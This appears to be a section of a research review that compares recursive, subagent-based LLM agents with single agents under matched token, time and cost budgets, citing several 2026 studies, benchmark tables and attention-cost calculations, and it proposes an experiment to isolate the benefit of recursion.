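Subagents also benefit from starting with a fresh context, free of old search results and abandoned attempts. A single agent can get some of this benefit by clearing its history. Clearing history accounted for most of Kimi K2.5's swarm gain on BrowseComp. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that an agent should be able to mark where a subtask begins and ends whether or not it delegates the work, because splitting tasks more finely through subagents requires more runs and messages.

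Parallel work mostly saves time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Saving time raises scores only if there is a deadline, or a limit that works like one.

Recursive training can also provide more feedback. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the faster learning in RAO to the subagents' own rewards and to the easier tasks that recursion creates. A flat agent could benefit from both if developers gave it the same subtasks as separate training problems. A simple check would be to run an RAO-trained model without subagents. If it still beat the flat-trained model, it would have learned more than how to delegate.

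### Reading a long text in chunks

Fresh contexts also save computation. In dense attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, the model compares every token with every other token in its context. For 131,072 tokens read at once, and for 16 chunks of 8,192, the numbers of comparisons are

$$131{,}072^2 \approx 17.2\text{ billion} \quad\text{and}\quad 16 \times 8{,}192^2 \approx 1.07\text{ billion}.$$

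Splitting the input into 16 equal chunks reduces the number of token comparisons by a factor of 16, and in general $k$ equal chunks reduce it by a factor of $k$. Most language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the count with and without chunking, so the factor stays the same.

The saving for the whole model is smaller, because the rest of the network does the same work per token whether or not the text is split. In a standard transformer that represents each token by $d$ numbers, attention over $n$ tokens takes roughly $n/(12d)$ times as much computation as everything else. With $d = 8{,}192$, the ratio is 1.33 for the full text and 0.08 for a chunk, so splitting reduces total computation by a factor of about 2.2. Many newer models would save even less, because most leading open-weight models now combine full attention with forms that need less computation, as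 Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*.

The split that produces this saving also puts 15 of every 16 pairs of tokens in different chunks, so no subagent sees both tokens. If a contract defines a term in chunk 2 and uses it in chunk 11, the subagent reading chunk 11 doesn't have the definition. Two facts at random places in the text have a 1 in 16 chance of being in the same chunk, and three facts have a 1 in 256 chance. The orchestrator can still connect them, but only if the subagents report them, possibly before anyone knows that they matter. This is harmless for labeling separate messages, but a serious problem for finding contradictions in a long testimony.

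Yakushev and colleagues built a system in which parallel instances of a model can read each other's internal memory while they work, so splitting a task hides less from each instance. This reduces the computational saving from splitting, since each instance again attends to text that the others wrote.

### What counts as the same budget

Whether recursion wins can depend on which resource the experimenter holds equal. Gandhi and colleagues report these averages for the hard crafting tasks that both the flat and the recursive agent solved. The cost row is an illustration. It assumes that a token reread from cache costs a tenth as much as a new input token, and that an output token costs five times as much as a new input token.

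| Resource | Flat | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, including rereading | 8.62 million | 1.23 million |
| Tokens written | 26,000 | 72,000 |
| Cost, in new input tokens | 990,000 | 645,000 |
| Time | 180 seconds | 73 seconds |

The recursive agent wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the flat agent but processed only a seventh as many in total. A flat agent rereads its whole history at every step, so its total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while each subagent rereads only its own short history. Matching the two agents on written tokens would therefore have given the recursive agent a smaller budget than it used here, while matching them on total tokens would have given it a far larger one.

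On the other two benchmarks, the recursive agent used more of every resource. It processed about 21 times as many tokens as the flat agent on Oolong-Real and 28 times as many on DeepDive. These comparisons again cover only tasks where both agents had some success.

To test whether extra attempts could make up the difference, Gandhi and colleagues ran the flat agent up to 25 times per task and kept the best result. This favors the flat agent, because in practice nobody knows which attempt is best. On hard crafting tasks it still succeeded only 48% of the time, compared with 88% for the recursive agent. On Oolong-Real it scored 0.291, compared with 0.320 for one recursive run. By the averages above, 25 flat attempts would use about 380,000 tokens and one recursive run about 325,000, so the total token budgets are roughly equal.

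That is the best evidence from RAO that tokens alone don't explain its gains. This evidence is weaker for Oolong-Real than for the crafting tasks, because the flat agent had learned to search for keywords, and 25 keyword searches can all miss the same thing. Gandhi and colleagues give no such comparison for DeepDive, where the difference in tokens was largest.

### Equal budgets when everything fits in one context

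Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a multi-agent system passes along. The messages are made from $C$, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality,

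$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. An ideal reader of $C$ can do at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$, because it could write the messages itself and answer from those.

The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models can fail to use information in their context. It also requires that $C$ contain everything the subagents read. If a file is too long for the single agent's window, subagents can report facts that $C$ lacks, and the inequality no longer applies. The argument therefore applies only to short inputs, and many of the tasks used to promote recursion have long ones.

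Tran and Kiela's experiments fit this prediction. They tested a single agent and five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts, with the same limit on thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps that workers carry out in turn. In the parallel design, it splits the question into roughly independent subtasks. The other three designs give each worker the whole question, so they add repetition or discussion but no decomposition. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

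| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| Sequential subtasks | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| Parallel subtasks | 0.322 | 0.369 | 0.399 |
| Different roles | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.423 |
| Debate | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.420 |
| Best of several answers | 0.280 | 0.333 | 0.420 |

With 10,000 tokens, the three designs without decomposition nearly matched the single agent, while the two that split the question stayed 3 to 4 points behind. Splitting the question, rather than using several agents, seems to have caused the loss. Most of the multi-agent designs did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela note that no design produces useful reasoning with so few. The token limit is also only a maximum, and the single agent used fewer tokens than the others.

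The sequential design sometimes succeeded where the single agent failed. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential design got wrong. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it also led the sequential design away from the question.

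Tran and Kiela also found that the sequential design overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the context's tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. A context with irrelevant sentences is more like an ordinary long document than one with masked or random tokens, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that splitting helps a model cope with clutter.

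Splitting the work did worse in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three instances of the same model, one to talk to the customer, one to operate the database, and one to advise on company policy. They gave the team a shared limit on written tokens, based on how many the single agent used. They didn't match total tokens because the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so doing so would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same instructions several times.

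Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team averaged 28 points lower than the single agent on the same budget. Without the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times its median token use. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the team had a serious handicap. The instance that gave orders couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The 28-point gap is therefore partly due to poor communication within the team. The roles were also fixed, so the result is little evidence about how a model would perform if it could choose whether to delegate.

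### Independent parts and dependent steps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, tested a wider range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The study covers 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs, and reports an equal budget for every design, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table compares the single agent with an orchestrator that directs subagents, and with whichever of the four multi-agent designs did best.

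| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.346 |

Performance on Finance Agent rose 80.8% in relative terms because its questions split into parts that can be researched separately. One subagent can read company filings while others look at news and operations, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. On PlanCraft, a crafting game in which each action changes what the agent can do next, all four multi-agent designs scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the item. The multi-agent system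 assigned one subagent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

The budgets may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. Overall, the single agent and the orchestrator succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the orchestrator's system used about three times as many tokens. It also took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The matched budget may leave out text that agents send each other or reread. If so, the losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, but some of the gain on Finance Agent may come from extra tokens.

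Kim and colleagues also derive a rule that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, or about 45% success. But the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the second number fixed, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.7 above it. Terminal-Bench doesn't fit the rule well either, since the single agent scored 34% there and an orchestrator still made things worse. In Yang and Shi's tests, the team lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Whether a task divides seems a better guide than how often a single agent solves it.

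Task size probably explains why the PlanCraft results differ from RAO's large gains on TextCraft-Synth, even though both benchmarks are crafting games based on Minecraft. The PlanCraft wall needs three actions, so there is almost nothing to delegate. A hard TextCraft-Synth item needs hundreds, and subagents can mostly work on its ingredients separately. Training also differed, since Kim and colleagues only prompted their models. Together, the results suggest that the same type of task can be sequential when it is small and parallel when it is large.

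Mathematics and programming are harder to classify. A proof can have separate lemmas, but the choice of lemmas often depends on what failed earlier, and a subagent without a record of those failures may repeat them. *WybeCoder* (2026) compares splitting the work into subgoals with working in sequence on the task of writing programs and proving them correct. Using subgoals was significantly better for Gemini 3, while working in sequence was better for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Sequential agents were especially efficient when compute was limited. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the system with subgoals kept improving over hundreds of model calls on larger sorting programs.

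Frontier models still differ in the same way. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has an agent build a server for running a language model and measures the server's income per GPU-hour. With the same budget and hardware, requiring the agent to assign at least five tasks to subagents raised Claude Opus 5.5's income from $7.31 to $10.32 and cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the server's core. When required to delegate, it assigned subagents small patches, gave them no access to a GPU, and followed one subagent's advice that a redesign was too risky. The split made the best solution less likely, because no subagent's task was large enough to include it. These comparisons are between individual runs, and because delegation was required, they don't show how either model would do when free to choose.

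### Longer context windows and better general training

If context windows keep growing, a model may soon be able to read almost any input directly. There is already some evidence for this, since GPT-5.4 read 320,000-token documents whole and scored about as well as the small model Sandlund trained to split them.

However, a model may not use all of a text that fits in its window. GPT-5's scores on complex tasks fell well before its window was full. Doubling the text's length also quadruples the comparisons in dense attention, and agents that work for weeks write new text as well as read it. Longer windows will probably make recursion unnecessary for many tasks that now need it, but the longest tasks will probably still exceed them.

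Better general training might also make a single agent good enough. Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Gemini without a token limit and found that both the single agent and the sequential design improved, but the sequential design never gained a systematic lead. The weakness of this argument is that it holds the tasks fixed. If a model improves from 30% to 80% on tasks that take a day, people will start giving it tasks that take a week, where its success rate may be 30% again and there is more work to divide. The sequential design also followed a fixed procedure, so its results don't show how much a model could gain if it were trained to choose its own splits.

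General training may instead teach recursion as one more skill, like web search or running code. If developers train models in products that include a tool for starting subagents, the models may learn to use it without a special method such as RAO. The best reason to doubt this is the weak prior that Sandlund found, since an outcome reward has little to reinforce when good splits are rare. GPT-6.1 Sol's poor splits suggest that even late-2026 models have more to learn.

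Training of this kind would still be explicit recursive training by the definition used here, so this disagreement is partly about terminology. Special training mechanisms, such as bonuses for delegation and separate rewards for subtasks, would become unnecessary. That seems plausible for a single level of delegation on tasks that divide easily. It is less likely for deep recursion, where a useful split may help only if subagents at several levels all succeed.

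### An experiment to isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would start from one base model with no known training in delegation and train three copies on the same root tasks. The first copy would be flat, with tools and a way to compact its history, but it could not call itself. The second would be recursive, with the same tools plus the ability to call itself. The third would also be flat, but part of its training would consist of subtasks that the recursive copy had created, with the same rewards for solving them.

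All three should get the same amount of training computation, not just the same number of updates, because one recursive attempt can contain dozens of trajectories. The experimenter would then test each copy with and without self-calls at several spending limits, recording tokens, time and cost. Each comparison below isolates a different part of the gain.

| Comparison at equal cost | What a difference would measure |
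|---|---|
| Recursive copy, with and without self-calls | The benefit of delegating during a task |
| Recursive copy and flat copy, both with self-calls | The benefit of training on delegation, including its extra feedback |
| Flat copy with subtask training and plain flat copy | The benefit of easier tasks and more feedback |
| Recursive copy with parallel and with one-at-a-time calls | The time saved by parallel work |

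For claim B to hold at a spending limit $B$, the recursive copy with self-calls has to beat the best result that either flat copy achieves in any harness:

$$S_B(m_{\text{rec}}, h_d) > \max_{m,\,h} S_B(m,h),$$

where $m$ ranges over the two flat copies and $h$ over the harnesses with and without self-calls. If the recursive copy leads at small budgets but the others catch up as $B$ grows, recursion makes the model more efficient. A lead that persists at every affordable budget would be much better evidence of added capability.

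The test tasks should be new to all three copies. They should include independent parts, steps that depend on earlier ones, and subtasks that don't resemble the whole task, as when adding a feature to a program. The experimenter should also repeat the tests in a second harness to check that the recursive copy learned more than how to use one tool.

Most existing comparisons are too small to settle this. An experiment needs about 1,600 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two scores near 50%, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same method can end with different scores. With a 4-billion-parameter model like the one in the RAO experiments, this would be a large project, but some smaller developers could afford it.
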